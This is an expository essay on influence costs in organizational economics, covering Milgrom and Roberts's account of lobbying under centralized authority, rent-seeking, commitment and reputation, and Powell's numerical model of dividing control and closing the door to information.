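# Influence activities and internal politics as a cost of centralized authority

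## What influence costs are and what they were meant to explain

Influence costs are the losses an organization bears because its members try to sway the decisions of the people in charge. The term comes from organizational economics, which studies how firms and other organizations work internally. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used the idea to explain why firms do not grow without limit, in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, edited by Alt and Shepsle (1990).

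Suppose a company has two divisions, one making pumps and one making valves, and the chief executive has $10 million to invest next year. No formula determines the split, so she will decide after hearing both division heads in March. From January on, each head has two senior engineers working on the presentation. The pump head uses his most hopeful salesman's forecast and omits the others. The valve head hears about this and spends a week preparing a rebuttal. Nobody tells an outright lie, and the chief executive wants only what is best for the company. Yet by March four engineers have each lost two months of their usual work, and she has to choose between two sets of figures, knowing that both are too optimistic but not by how much.

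The division heads are engaged in influence activity, which is effort to sway a decision maker for one's own or one's unit's benefit. It includes lobbying, self-promotion and slanted reporting. Their effort is worthwhile only because the chief executive has discretion, the freedom to decide case by case rather than follow a preset rule. If the company always split its investment according to last year's sales, the engineers would have stayed at their benches, though the money might have gone to the wrong division. She also holds centralized authority, the right of a top decision maker to intervene in decisions made at lower levels, with little interference from anyone else.

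The heads must also care how she decides. Each must have a stake in the decision, meaning a possible gain or loss for which nobody compensates him. Milgrom (1986), in *Quasirents, Influence and Organization Form*, traced such stakes to the cost of changing jobs. A worker who would find it costly to leave signs a contract that covers wages and much else, but it will not compensate him for everything his employer later decides. He will prefer some assignments to others, such as those that let him learn or show his ability, so he has a reason to lobby for them.

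### Coase's question

Economists in the 1930s usually described an economy as coordinated by prices, with labor moving to uses where it earns more. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that this description fails inside a company, where a workman moves from department Y to department X because somebody orders him to. He asked why firms exist at all if prices coordinate so well.

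He answered that markets cost something to use. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. They can save some of that expense with a long contract, but then they have to say now what they will want in three years, which they often don't know. A firm replaces these contracts with one, under which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

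Coase asked why one big firm doesn't carry out all production if managing transactions inside a firm saves costs. He answered that returns to management diminish. As an entrepreneur takes on more transactions, each additional one costs more to organize, and he makes more mistakes in allocating labor and materials, especially when the work is varied and spread over many places. Some people may also want higher pay to work in a large firm than in a small one. The firm stops growing when organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving that transaction to the market or another firm.

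This rule for where growth stops is hard to fault, but it does much less to explain why the returns should diminish. An overstretched entrepreneur can hire deputies. He could even buy a rival, let it run exactly as before and intervene only where that helps. Milgrom and Roberts reject this possibility, arguing that anyone with the authority to intervene well can also intervene badly. They saw the same gap in arguments about socialism. Fred Taylor had argued in a presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in 1929, that a socialist state could decide what to produce by much the same procedure as a capitalist economy. If a planner can copy whatever the market does well and improve on the rest, it's unclear why planning should ever do worse.

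### Bargaining costs, the price of using markets

Economists after Coase called the costs he had in mind transaction costs. These are the costs of planning, negotiating, revising and enforcing what two or more parties will do together, plus the losses from any bad decisions they make along the way. The theory's central claim is that business tends to settle into whichever arrangement keeps these costs low. Milgrom and Roberts thought this too vague to be useful, because anyone defending an arrangement that looks wasteful can say the observer has overlooked some transaction cost. So they tried to identify the main cost on each side, and on the market's side they chose bargaining.

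The received view, which they associate with the economist Oliver Williamson, emphasized specialized assets, which are investments that lose much of their value outside one particular relationship. The standard example is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors and in the 1920s refused to build plants next to the carmaker's own. The usual explanation is that Fisher feared General Motors would force its prices down once the plants were built there and could serve no other customer.

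Milgrom and Roberts accept that the fear was real but deny that it is enough to spoil the deal. Say Fisher expects General Motors to squeeze $30 million out of it later. General Motors can pay $30 million towards the plant today, and Fisher is no worse off for building in the right place. Their general argument has two dates. Let x stand for the actions the two parties take at the first date and U₁ and U₂ for what each party gets from them directly; let y, V₁ and V₂ be the same things at the second date. If bargaining is costless, then at the second date the parties will pick whatever y makes V₁ + V₂ largest in the circumstances, and use side payments to settle who gets what. Both can foresee this at the first date. Costless bargaining there leads them to choose x so as to reach

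max over x of E[ U₁ + U₂ + max over y of E(V₁ + V₂) ],

where E is the expected value given what the parties know at that date. But this is also the most that a perfect long-term contract could achieve. Bargaining strength changes the split and leaves the actions alone.

The proof assumes that the parties care only about expected money, have the cash to make the payments, hold the same beliefs and can agree freely on what to do now. These are strong assumptions, and the result is best read as a way of identifying the source of inefficiency. It shows that the market outcome is efficient even when long-term contracts are impossible and assets are specialized, as long as bargaining is costless, so the inefficiency must come from bargaining costs.

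Rational bargainers can waste none of the gains from trade or all of them. In a game that John Nash introduced, two people each demand a share of one dollar. If the demands fit within the dollar, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Any split of the dollar is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing his demand alone. Another equilibrium is for each to demand the whole dollar and get nothing. When a buyer faces two sellers instead of one, nearly all the wasteful equilibria disappear and the buyer takes the whole gain. This would explain why specialized assets seemed to be the cause of bargaining costs, since they tie two parties together and leave neither with an alternative partner.

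Bargainers also waste effort gathering information. De Beers, which supplied more than four fifths of the world's diamonds in 1980, sold them in boxes it packed itself, each at a fixed price, and stopped inviting buyers who refused their box. Milgrom and Roberts interpret this practice as a way to keep both sides from inspecting every stone merely to gain a bargaining advantage. A buyer who claims an item is worth only fifty dollars to her, when it is worth eighty, will sometimes lose a purchase that would have benefited both sides.

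A boss can end all of this by giving an order, which is the advantage of a firm. De Beers had already moved partway toward this by allocating the stones itself.

### What central authority costs

Against that advantage Milgrom and Roberts set four costs, which they expect wherever a central authority has discretion to intervene.

1. The authority intervenes too often. Managers tend to feel that intervening is their job, and some have a private interest in the result, such as a protégé in line for a promotion.
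2. People spend time on influence that they would otherwise spend on their work. Some of it is defensive, like the valve head's week of rebuttals.
3. Decisions rest on distorted information. The US Congress has to rely on the military for the facts behind military budgets, and it cannot disentangle real security needs from career ambitions and rivalry between the services.
4. The organization adopts rules and structures that contain influence and that would be inefficient if influence were no problem. A company that splits its investment by last year's sales gets its engineers back, but it will starve a small division with a good idea.

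Excessive intervention depends on a flaw in the boss's judgment, character or incentives. An organization can reduce it by appointing honest and able people and giving them reason to care about the organization's results. The other three costs, the influence costs proper, remain even when the boss has no such flaw. The chief executive in the pump and valve company did nothing wrong, but she needed facts that only the division heads had, and she could not convincingly promise to disregard what they told her. This is the most original part of the account, because it explains why central control is costly without assuming that the people at the top are incompetent or dishonest.

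In practice the two kinds of cost are hard to tell apart. The chapter's main business case is Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in the United States, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and resolved to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had been paying its key people large bonuses tied to production. Within a year 34 percent of its managers, 25 percent of its explorationists and 19 percent of its production staff had left, and Tenneco could no longer keep it as a distinct unit. One Tenneco executive said the company had to apply the same standard of pay to everyone. Employees elsewhere in Tenneco may have coveted Houston's bonuses and made the exception too hard to keep up, which would be an influence cost. Or head office may have seen a chance to save on wages and misjudged the result, which would be a mistaken intervention by the boss. Milgrom and Roberts think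 it was probably a combination, and the departure figures can't settle the matter. They do show that a promise of independence can fail within months of a purchase. On either explanation, the trouble began when somebody at Tenneco gained the authority to change Houston's pay.

### Bribery, shirking and rent-seeking

Influence activity differs from corruption, though the two are easy to confuse. A bribe requires a boss who will take it, whereas the division heads were trying to sway an honest one. The harm also comes about differently. A bribe only moves money from one party to the other, so together they lose nothing by it. The loss comes from the worse supplier who wins the contract, or the good project an official blocks because nobody paid him. In the budget case, the two months the engineers spent are lost even if the chief executive makes the right choice.

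Shirking, in economics, means withholding effort that an employer cannot observe. The division heads instead worked hard at the wrong thing. If the boss had no discretion, lobbying would have no target, but an idle employee could be just as idle as before. The usual remedies also differ. Gibbons (2009), in *Inside Organizations*, a survey of the economics of internal organization, places incentive pay under an approach he labels "pricing" and the influence model under "politics", which deals with important actions that nobody can put a price on. He adds that the sociologist Michel Crozier made similar arguments informally in 1964.

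Rent-seeking is the concept closest to influence costs. The economist Gordon Tullock described it in 1967, before it had a name. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock 2003) later illustrated it with a firm that can earn a monopoly profit of $100 if it first spends $99 on driving out its competitors. The firm will spend the $99, leaving an accounting profit of $1, and the resources behind the $99 will have gone into winning a privilege. Tullock likened this to theft, where the burglar's tools and the householder's locks are both a cost to society, separate from the value of what is stolen.

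Krueger (1974), in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, reached the idea independently and supplied the term "rent seeking". She studied import licenses. Where a government handed them out in proportion to factory capacity, a firm could profit by building capacity it would never use, because the extra capacity qualified it for more licenses. She estimated that all such government-made privileges were worth 7.3 percent of national income in India in 1964, and that import licenses alone were worth about 15 percent of national product in Turkey in 1968. David Henderson notes in his entry on the subject for Econlib, an online economics library, that Krueger did not estimate how much people used up in competing for these privileges, and that Tullock tentatively concluded that such spending in democracies is not very large.

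Henderson also gives the standard usage, in which the word covers lobbying a government for privileges but not asking one's employer for a raise. Milgrom and Roberts object to the assumption behind that distinction. They argue that any centralization of authority, public or private, makes intervention possible and so invites costly efforts to bring it about. But the division heads' presentations, though slanted, contain facts the chief executive needs, whereas Tullock's $99 buys nothing that anyone else wants. Milgrom had accordingly weighed influence costs against the better appraisal, coordination and planning that an executive with discretion can provide.

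Milgrom and Roberts support their claim about public and private authority with a general argument and illustrations that don't all point the same way. They hold that executives have more discretion than courts or regulators, who must justify what they do by a rule and cannot replace a plant manager or hand out a bonus. By that reasoning, influence should be worse in a company than in front of a judge. But their example of influence in government is George Shultz, the former US Secretary of State, who complained that in Washington "nothing ever gets settled" and added that running a company, or even a university, was not like that. The two observations are compatible if Washington leaves more decisions open than a company does, and for longer. On this account, influence depends on how much discretion somebody has and how much others stand to gain from its use, and a government office or a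 head office can have a lot of both or very little.

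## Why a decision maker cannot simply ignore lobbying

People lobby because they think it might work. So the chief executive of the pump and valve company might announce in January that she will disregard every presentation, and that anyone who lobbies her will lose his bonus. In their chapter for Alt and Shepsle, Milgrom and Roberts grant that such a policy sometimes works, and they assume that organizations use it wherever it does. Their theory covers the remaining cases, where four conditions hold together: somebody has discretion over a decision, other people have a stake in it, those people also supply most of the information about it, and the decision maker cannot commit herself in advance to a decision rule that she will later be tempted to break.

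### Taking the conditions away one at a time

Taking away the chief executive's discretion, say by splitting investment according to last year's sales, would end the lobbying but also prevent some interventions that would have helped. If she keeps her authority but rarely uses it, division heads still have a reason to lobby her, because she could intervene even after leaving them alone for years.

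A fixed rule can also encourage wasted effort, like the idle factory capacity that qualified Krueger's importers for licenses. The rule has to depend on something people can't easily change. If it uses last year's sales, the division heads can't change that figure in January, but by December both may be offering customers foolish discounts to raise this year's sales.

Milgrom and Roberts cite American liability lawsuits in the 1980s as a case in which discretion grew. As novel legal arguments succeeded more often, the courts acted more like an authority with discretion, and litigants spent more trying to win the sums now within reach. The case is only an illustration, since they give no figures for the spending. They add that limits on damage awards, which are puzzling under standard economic theory, make sense as a way to reduce this spending. Such limits reduce what the parties have at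 stake without changing the judge's discretion over who wins.

If both division heads could expect the same pay and the same career whichever division got the $10 million, neither would gain by slanting a forecast, and the chief executive could keep her discretion and still hear the facts. Companies rarely come close to removing managers' stakes in this way, for reasons that lie in the employment contract.

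If a decision maker could measure each project's return with an instrument that nobody in the company could tamper with, the division heads would care about her decision as much as before, but nothing they did would affect it. Milgrom and Roberts assumed the opposite in 1988, that the useful information is directly available only to members of the organization who have a personal stake. That assumption is strong but often fair, because the person who knows most about the market for pumps is usually the person running the pump division. Executives also learn much of what they know in meetings and conversations, where they can ask about whatever is unclear. Milgrom and Roberts count this as an advantage over courts, which have to work from written reports and the arguments of opposing sides, but the same meetings and conversations also give interested people a chance to make their case.

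Employees may lobby even when they know no more than the boss does, because they can still shape the evidence she relies on. In Gibbons's simplified version of the theory, neither the boss nor the employee knows the true state of affairs. Both will see the same piece of evidence about it, which the employee can inflate with some effort. The boss correctly infers how much he has inflated it and discounts it accordingly, so she is never fooled. He inflates it anyway, because if she expected him not to, she would take the evidence at face value and he would gain by inflating it. People can also shape evidence through their decisions, without saying anything. A manager who worries about his superiors' opinion may turn down a risky but profitable investment because a failure would look bad on his record.

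The remaining reason is that the chief executive cannot commit in advance to how she will decide. If she could bind herself in January, and everybody knew it, she could choose a rule by weighing the engineers' lost work against the benefit of a better decision. She might decide to ignore presentations entirely, or to accept two pages from each side. Without commitment, she makes the decision in March, when the engineers have already spent their two months.

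### Why employment contracts leave people with a stake

In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) argues that when changing jobs is costly, even an efficient contract usually leaves workers with stakes that lead them to lobby. A contract is efficient if no other contract would make one side better off without making the other worse off. On this view, those stakes are part of a deal that both sides wanted when they signed it.

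Workers might not want compensation for decisions that go against them, and the economics of insurance gives one reason why. In an invented example, a company hires an engineer who is equally likely to spend next year at either of two sites, one of them more pleasant than the other. Her satisfaction equals the square root of her pay in thousands of dollars, plus 2 points if she gets the pleasant site. The square root reflects that an extra dollar matters less to her the more she already has.

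On flat pay of $64,000 she gets 8 points at the unpleasant site and 10 at the pleasant one, an average of 9. Suppose the company instead compensates her fully for the posting, paying $49,000 at the pleasant site and $81,000 at the unpleasant one. She then gets 9 points at either site (7 + 2 at the pleasant one), so she is no better off on average, but the company pays an average of $65,000, which is $1,000 more. The extra money only makes up for the variation in her pay, which she dislikes. Flat pay between $64,000 and $65,000 would leave both her and the company better off than full compensation.

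Once she has signed, though, the posting is worth 2 points to her, and no money will make up for missing it. Whoever assigns the postings can expect her to lobby for it, because she now has a chance to improve her odds in a gamble that was fair when she accepted the contract.

This contract works only if the move to another employer itself involves some loss for the employee. Suppose other employers offer her jobs worth 9 points and she can move without any loss. At the unpleasant site on $64,000 she has only 8, so she leaves unless the company raises her pay to $81,000. At the pleasant site, the company can find somebody else who will do the job for $49,000. Competition therefore forces the company to compensate for the difference between the sites, and she no longer minds where she goes. If the move itself would take away more than 1 point, because of a house, a child's school or skills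 that only this company uses, she stays at 8 and still has a stake in where she is sent.

The result has limits. If the unpleasant site is also an expensive place to live, an extra dollar is worth more to her there, and even an efficient contract will pay her more. So contracts are likely to cover rents and fares but leave out much of what people fight over at work, such as interesting assignments, status and a boss they like. By the same reasoning, lobbying should be heavier among long-serving specialists than among temporary staff who could quickly find work elsewhere. Milgrom then asked which decisions a company should remove from its managers' control for this reason.

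### A promise the firm will want to break

Milgrom and Roberts illustrate the commitment problem with a promotion. A firm wants its employees to work hard, so it would like to promise the next senior job to the most productive of them. But by the time the job falls vacant, that work is already done. The firm now wants whoever would do the senior job best, and it may judge from training and other credentials that this is someone else, in which case it breaks its promise. The candidates expected this, so they spent part of their time polishing their credentials instead of working.

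Economists call a plan dynamically consistent if the planner will still want to carry it out when the time comes. The plan to ignore credentials is not dynamically consistent, and neither is the plan to ignore lobbying in general.

Suppose two candidates for a post each produce 100 a year if they spend all their time on their work. Each can divert 20 percent of that time to building credentials, which reduces output by 20 per candidate, or 40 in all. Choosing by credentials gives the firm a better appointment, a gain of 10 whether or not the candidates have spent time building them.

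| | Output | Gain from a better appointment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates trust the promise, and the firm keeps it | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Candidates trust the promise, and the firm looks at credentials anyway | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| Candidates expect the firm to look, and it does | 160 | 10 | 170 |

If the firm could bind itself not to look, it would get 200, which is 30 more than the 170 it gets now. But by the day of the decision, output is already fixed at either 200 or 160, and looking adds 10 in either case, so the firm looks. The candidates can foresee this, so output is 160 and the firm ends up with 170.

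Both candidates polish, even though their efforts largely cancel out, because each gains by it whatever the other does. Suppose the promotion is worth 30 to whoever gets it, and the output lost to polishing costs a candidate 2 in bonus. If only one candidate polishes, his chance of promotion rises from 50 to 90 percent. If his rival is polishing too, it rises from 10 to 50 percent. Either way, he gains 40 percent of 30, which is 12, and loses 2. When both polish, they give up 4 in bonus between them and still have an even chance of promotion.

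The decision maker pays attention to lobbying because she wants only to make the best appointment for the firm. Someone even more devoted to the firm would do the same.

The firm's discretion hurts it when the better appointment is worth between 0 and 40. The firm looks whenever the better appointment is worth anything, but letting people polish and then looking is worthwhile only if that appointment is worth more than the 40 lost in output. The range shrinks if the polishing does some good. A candidate who spends his 20 percent on a course in managing people may become a better manager, and then part of the 40 was an investment. Milgrom and Roberts accept that influence activity can benefit an organization, so the 40 should be read as the loss after any such benefit.

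The firm may not be able to put its promise in a contract. Milgrom and Roberts, following Williamson, give several reasons why contracts always have gaps. People cannot foresee every circumstance, and planning for each one often costs more than dealing with it when it arises. Ordinary language is ambiguous, and a court can enforce only what it can verify. If a contract promised promotion to the most productive worker, a judge would have to determine who that was, which would be hard if one candidate ran the night shift and the other trained new staff.

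A firm might instead base promotions on a measure of output that a court could check, such as units produced. But as Gibbons stresses about incentive pay, firms tend to get what they pay for. If the firm promotes people for the number of units they produce, they stop polishing their credentials but neglect quality, the training of new staff, and anything else the measure omits.

Threatening to punish lobbying doesn't help much either, because the chief executive can't commit to carrying out the threat. When the head of the valve division points out a mistake in the pump forecast, he is lobbying, but he may also be right. If he is, she does better to correct the figure than to ignore the mistake, and if she cuts his bonus for speaking up, she will hear about fewer mistakes next year.

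The same argument counts against buying a rival and promising to intervene only where that helps. Each intervention may well look helpful at the time. People in the acquired company know this in advance, so they start preparing their case when they could be running the business.

### When reputation can replace a binding promise

Milgrom and Roberts write that commitments are impossible as long as the people at the top keep the right to intervene selectively. This seems too strong, because firms fill senior jobs repeatedly, and if a firm breaks its word this year, nobody may believe it next year.

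Economists call an agreement of this kind a relational contract. No court enforces it, and each side keeps to it because the relationship is worth more than the gain from cheating. Gibbons gives the example of Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer known for paying workers by the piece. About half of a worker's pay there is a bonus that depends on the supervisor's opinion of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. The company pays these bonuses even though a court could hardly rule on whether a worker had been dependable enough.

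The model Gibbons sets out to explain this is short. In each period a boss pays a salary s and promises a bonus B if the worker's contribution turns out to be high. Both of them can see whether it was, but a court cannot. If they deal only once, the boss will keep the bonus for herself. The worker knows it and makes no effort. If they expect to go on dealing indefinitely, and the worker will never trust her again after one broken promise, she has something to lose. Let H be the value to her of a high contribution, V the value the relationship creates per period when the worker believes in the bonus (after subtracting the cost of his effort), U₀ what he could get elsewhere, and r the interest rate per period. She pays if

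H − s − B + (V − U₀)/r ≥ H − s,

which simplifies to

B ≤ (V − U₀)/r.

The left side is what she saves by cheating today. The right side is today's value of all the future gains she would lose.

In the promotion example, breaking the promise gains the firm 10 once, by raising its payoff from 200 to 210. After that, the candidates expect the manager to look, and the firm gets 170 a year instead of 200. If a promotion comes up every year and the interest rate is 10 percent, the lost 30 a year is worth 30/0.1 = 300 today. A firm would have to be very impatient to give up 300 for 10. Even a manager who has a 50 percent chance of leaving each year, and doesn't care what happens after she leaves, would value the future trust at 25, which is more than 10, and keep her word.

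On these figures, reputation comfortably solves the problem. Anyone who relies on the commitment argument therefore needs to explain where reputation fails, which it does in several cases.

A promise to ignore lobbying can fail when decisions are rare. If the senior job falls vacant only once in fifteen years, future trust is worth about 9.4 today, slightly less than the 10 the firm gains by looking at the candidates' credentials. Mergers and the choice of a new chief executive come up about that seldom, and people have the most at stake in them. A known end date weakens the promise even more. A manager who will retire after three more promotions has no reason to keep her promise at the last one. Everybody knows this, so she has no trust left to protect at the second, and then none at the first. A firm can also break a promise it has kept for years if the gain is unusually large. If one candidate's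 credentials pointed to an appointment worth more than 300 extra, the firm would make it and accept the consequences.

The deeper problem is that people may not be able to tell whether the firm broke its promise. In Gibbons's model, a court cannot see the worker's contribution, but the worker and the boss both can. Reputation can enforce a promise without a court, but only if the people concerned agree on what happened. The losing candidate in a promotion sees who won but not why. The winner may have had both better credentials and better output, or the loser may simply believe that his own output was better.

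If discovery were reliable, a small chance of it would be enough to keep the firm honest. With 300 at risk and 10 to gain, one chance in thirty would be enough. But disappointed candidates may also suspect a firm that kept its word. If they stop trusting it on suspicion alone, honesty does less to protect the firm's reputation. This reduces the future gains that give the firm a reason to stay honest.

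A chief executive needs facts from her division heads, so she would like to promise to use their facts and ignore their salesmanship. Nobody else could tell whether she had kept that promise, and she might not be sure herself. A promise to promote by seniority is much easier to check, because anyone can look up the dates. Gibbons distinguishes the credibility of a promise from its clarity and notes that the simple model deals only with credibility. The model assumes that both sides know what work deserves a bonus and what bonus would be appropriate.

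A boss may find it hard to make a clear and credible promise to ignore lobbying. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, ask why valuable management practices spread slowly, even when competitors understand them and have strong incentives to adopt them. Gibbons's survey suggests that building relational contracts helps to explain why similar organizations perform differently for years. If that is right, employees in some firms will believe a boss who promises not to be swayed, while employees in similar firms will not, and announcing a policy won't be enough to earn their trust.

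The same reasoning applies when a boss promises to leave a whole area of decisions to somebody else. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. She can still delegate informally if the relationship gives her enough reason not to overrule people. They examined this under two assumptions about information and found that the choice of assumption affects decisions beyond the facts it adds. One possible reason is that a boss who studies every proposal will keep finding some she would have done differently and be tempted to overrule them, while a boss who never sees the details has little reason to reject a proposal.

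Tenneco's resolve to leave Houston Oil alone was an informal grant of autonomy. Houston Oil's staff had not worked for Tenneco before, so they could not judge from experience how long the resolve would last. Oil companies are also bought too rarely for a new owner to build up much of a record, so the staff had little reputation to go on. Reputation should work better for decisions that the same people make often, by a standard that everyone can check, such as yearly bonuses tied to a production count.

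## How much effort goes into influence: a model with numbers

People will lobby a boss who cannot convince them that lobbying is useless. Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, derived a formula for how much effort they will put into lobbying, and used it to compare ways of allocating control between two managers. In the model, each decision belongs to one of the managers and the other tries to sway it; there is no neutral chief executive. A version of this working paper appeared in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* in 2015.

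### Two managers and a survey

Powell's example has two managers, here called Lena and Rob, who share a product's reputation. Lena makes the parts, and Rob turns them into the finished product. They have to decide how strongly the advertising and the packaging should each stress durability over novelty. Each decision is represented by a number, and a higher number means more stress on durability. Some number s would suit the customers best, but neither manager knows what it is. Lena wants both decisions a little above s, because durability shows off her parts, and Rob wants them a little below.

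Even if both knew s exactly, they would want decisions that differ by some amount Δ, which is their disagreement. For each decision, a manager loses α/2 times the square of its distance from his or her ideal, where α measures how much that manager cares. A decision that misses the ideal by 2 therefore causes four times the loss of one that misses by 1.

Before anyone decides, both managers see the results of a customer survey. The results equal s plus random error, plus any tilt the managers have added, such as by rewording the questions. A manager who adds a tilt of size x loses work worth x²/2. The loss rises faster than the tilt because people give up their least useful tasks first. The first hour spent rewording questions may only replace some filing, but by the twentieth hour the manager is giving up time needed to run the plant.

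The managers should give the survey more weight if it is accurate, and less if they already knew a lot. Let V be the variance of s in the managers' view before the survey, and W the variance of the survey's error. The right weight is φ = V/(V + W), which lies between 0 and 1. When V and W are equal, φ is 0.5, and a result 4 points higher than expected should raise the best estimate of s by 2.

Lena and Rob can agree beforehand on who controls which decision, and one can pay the other for control, so they will choose the arrangement with the smallest joint loss. They cannot write the decisions themselves into a contract or bargain over them once the results are in. For now, they also have to work with each other. Lena could buy Rob's plant and replace him, but Powell assumes that the disagreement comes from private interests such as a career, and the new manager would have the same interests.

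### Why the effort continues when nobody is fooled

Suppose Lena controls both decisions. If Rob adds a little more tilt than she expects, each decision moves towards his ideal by φ times the extra tilt. On average each decision lies Δ away from that ideal, and at that distance one unit of movement saves him α × Δ. An extra unit of tilt is therefore worth α × Δ × φ to him for each decision he does not control. Let N be the number of those decisions. On the cost side, the slope of x²/2 is x, so one more unit of tilt costs him x when he is already at x. He stops where the two are equal:

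effort = N × Δ × α × φ.

With α = 1, Δ = 1 and φ = 0.5, Rob puts in an effort of 2 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 1, which costs him 0.5. Lena makes no effort, because there is no decision-maker left for her to persuade.

Lena can work out that Rob has pushed the results down by 1, so she adds 1 back and makes the decisions she would have made with an honest survey. Powell calls this correction "interpretive adjustment", a term from the organization theorists Richard Cyert and James March. It makes Rob's effort useless to him, but he would do worse if he stopped. Lena doesn't see how hard he worked on the survey, so she would add 1 to an honest result too. Each decision would then be 1.5 away from his ideal, on average, instead of 1. His loss on the two decisions would rise from 1 to 2.25, and he would save only 0.5 in effort.

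Lena can't end this by trusting Rob, because his best choice would then be a tilt of two thirds. Only at a tilt of exactly 1 does his best choice match what she expects.

Less obviously, the factor φ implies that a more accurate survey attracts more tilting, because Lena relies on it more. Tilting also increases for a new kind of product that neither manager knows much about, since the survey is then most of what they have to go on. A company that pays for better market research will get better decisions from it, but should also expect its managers to spend more time on the wording of the questions.

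The cost of Rob's effort rises faster than the disagreement, Δ, because it depends on the square of the effort. At Δ = 2, his effort doubles to 2 and its cost quadruples to 2. At Δ = 0.5, the cost is 0.125. At Δ = 0, he makes no effort, however much he cares about the product and however closely Lena studies the survey. They would still lose something because random error in the survey would make their decisions miss s, but neither would gain by tilting the survey.

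### Spreading control over two people

If Lena instead controls the advertising and Rob the packaging, each has one decision to lobby over, so with both α's at 1 each makes an effort of 0.5. Total effort is still 1, but each manager's effort costs only 0.5²/2 = 0.125, so the total cost falls from 0.5 to 0.25. It falls because a manager who spends a little time on politics gives up only minor tasks, but has to give up more important ones as that time grows. Powell shows that dividing control between equally concerned managers lowers the total cost whenever the cost of effort is proportional to effort raised to any power above 1, not just the square.

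Powell illustrates the opposite move with IBM. In 1984 the company took power away from its personal computer division in Boca Raton, Florida. The division's head then regularly spent several days a week at headquarters in Armonk, New York, seeking approvals and handling internal politics, and left many of the division's details to others. IBM later changed the reporting structure too, which reduced the opportunities for lobbying. Drawing on a history by Timothy Bresnahan, Shane Greenstein and Rebecca Henderson, Powell says this change also led to IBM's failure to keep its early lead in personal computers. That link is hard to establish from one company, but the division head's travel fits the formula well, since N had gone up for him.

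Even if dividing control always saves effort, giving one manager both decisions can be better when she cares more about them than the other manager does. Let Lena's α_L be 1.2 and Rob's α_R be 1, with Δ = 1. If Lena decides everything, Rob has to live with two decisions he dislikes, for a loss of 1. If they divide control, each has to live with one, for a joint loss of (1.2 + 1)/2 = 1.1. Giving Rob a decision therefore adds 0.1 to the joint loss, before counting any lobbying.

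Lobbying costs 2φ² when Lena has both decisions. With divided control it costs ½ × (1.2² + 1²) × φ² = 1.22φ², so dividing saves 0.78φ². That is worth the 0.1 if φ² is at least 0.128, or φ at least about 0.36. The general condition for dividing control is

φ² ≥ (α_L − α_R)/(3α_R² − α_L²).

The level of disagreement doesn't change which arrangement costs less, because it multiplies both the loss from unwelcome decisions and the cost of lobbying by the same Δ². This result depends on the cost of effort being quadratic. If the marginal cost of effort rose at an increasing rate, more disagreement would favor dividing control.

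The condition applies only when α_L is less than about 1.73 times α_R. Above that ratio, Lena would lobby so hard over the one decision she had given away that dividing control would increase the cost of lobbying. When α_R is 1, the required φ already reaches its maximum of 1 at an α_L of about 1.56, and above that value Lena should have both decisions however good the survey is. Higher stakes for both managers lower the required φ. If both α's double, to 2.4 and 2, it drops from 0.36 to 0.25, because the cost of lobbying grows with the square of α, while the loss from an unwelcome decision grows only in proportion to α.

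This trade-off requires the second decision. Gibbons's *Four Formal(izable) Theories of the Firm?* had examined a single decision, and Powell points out that in that case the manager who cares more should always have control. She has more to lose from a decision she dislikes, and she would lobby harder if she didn't have control.

### Closing the door

The managers can also reduce φ directly. A closed-door policy is a rule that keeps a decision maker from hearing, or acting on, information that interested parties can shape. In the example, Lena would decide without seeing the survey. Rob would then have no reason to influence it, but Lena would have to rely on what she already knew.

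Let V, the uncertainty about s before the survey, be 1. With α's of 1.2 and 1 and φ = 0.5, deciding blind costs the two managers φ × (α_L + α_R) × V = 1.1. At Δ = 1 it saves them 0.5 in lobbying, so the door should stay open. At Δ = 2 it saves 2, and they should close it. When Lena has both decisions, the rule in general is to close the door if

2 × α_R² × Δ² × φ > (α_L + α_R) × V.

A closed door therefore suits people who disagree strongly about something they already know a good deal about. If they know very little, V is large, and the harm from losing the survey outweighs the benefit of preventing even a lot of tilting.

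The table gives the joint loss under each arrangement, with the α's still at 1.2 and 1. This loss includes the loss from the survey's random error, or from having no survey.

| | Divided control, open door | Lena decides both, open door | Lena decides both, closed door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor survey (φ = 0.2), Δ = 1 | 2.91 | **2.84** | 3.20 |
| Better survey (φ = 0.5), Δ = 1 | **2.51** | 2.60 | 3.20 |
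| Better survey (φ = 0.5), Δ = 2 | 6.72 | 7.10 | **6.20** |

Each arrangement is best in one row. When the survey is poor, people put little effort into tilting it, and it is best for Lena to decide everything. When the survey is better, it is worth dividing control. Once disagreement grows past a Δ of about 1.65, it is best for Lena to decide everything behind a closed door.

The table leaves out divided control with a closed door because it is never best. Nobody lobbies once the door is closed, so dividing control can't reduce lobbying any further, and Lena, who cares more, should have both decisions. Likewise, rigid rules are worth more where one person is in charge. At Δ = 1 in the better-survey case, closing the door saves 0.5 in lobbying if Lena has both decisions, but only about 0.3 if she and Rob have one each.

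Powell uses this to revise Oliver Williamson's argument. Williamson held that firms can often settle minor conflicts more efficiently by order than separate companies can by haggling, and he treated bureaucracy as an extra cost that keeps firms from growing. In the last row of the table, putting Lena in charge raises the joint loss from 6.72 to 7.10 if she keeps looking at the survey, because Rob now works so hard on it. The loss falls to 6.20 only if she stops looking. On this reading, bureaucracy makes the orders worthwhile, and a firm that centralized control but stayed open to influence would waste more effort on haggling than before.

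The managers could also close the door partway, by adding noise to the survey or shutting only some lines of communication. Halving φ this way causes half as much loss from missing information as closing the door completely, but it removes three quarters of the cost of lobbying, because that cost is proportional to φ². In the last row, this brings the joint loss down to 6.15, slightly less than with the door fully closed.

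All of this requires Lena to commit to not looking at the survey. The commitment problem is the same as with the promised promotion, because once Rob has left the survey alone, Lena would like to look at it. Powell assumes that organizations can solve this problem, for example by deciding before the information arrives.

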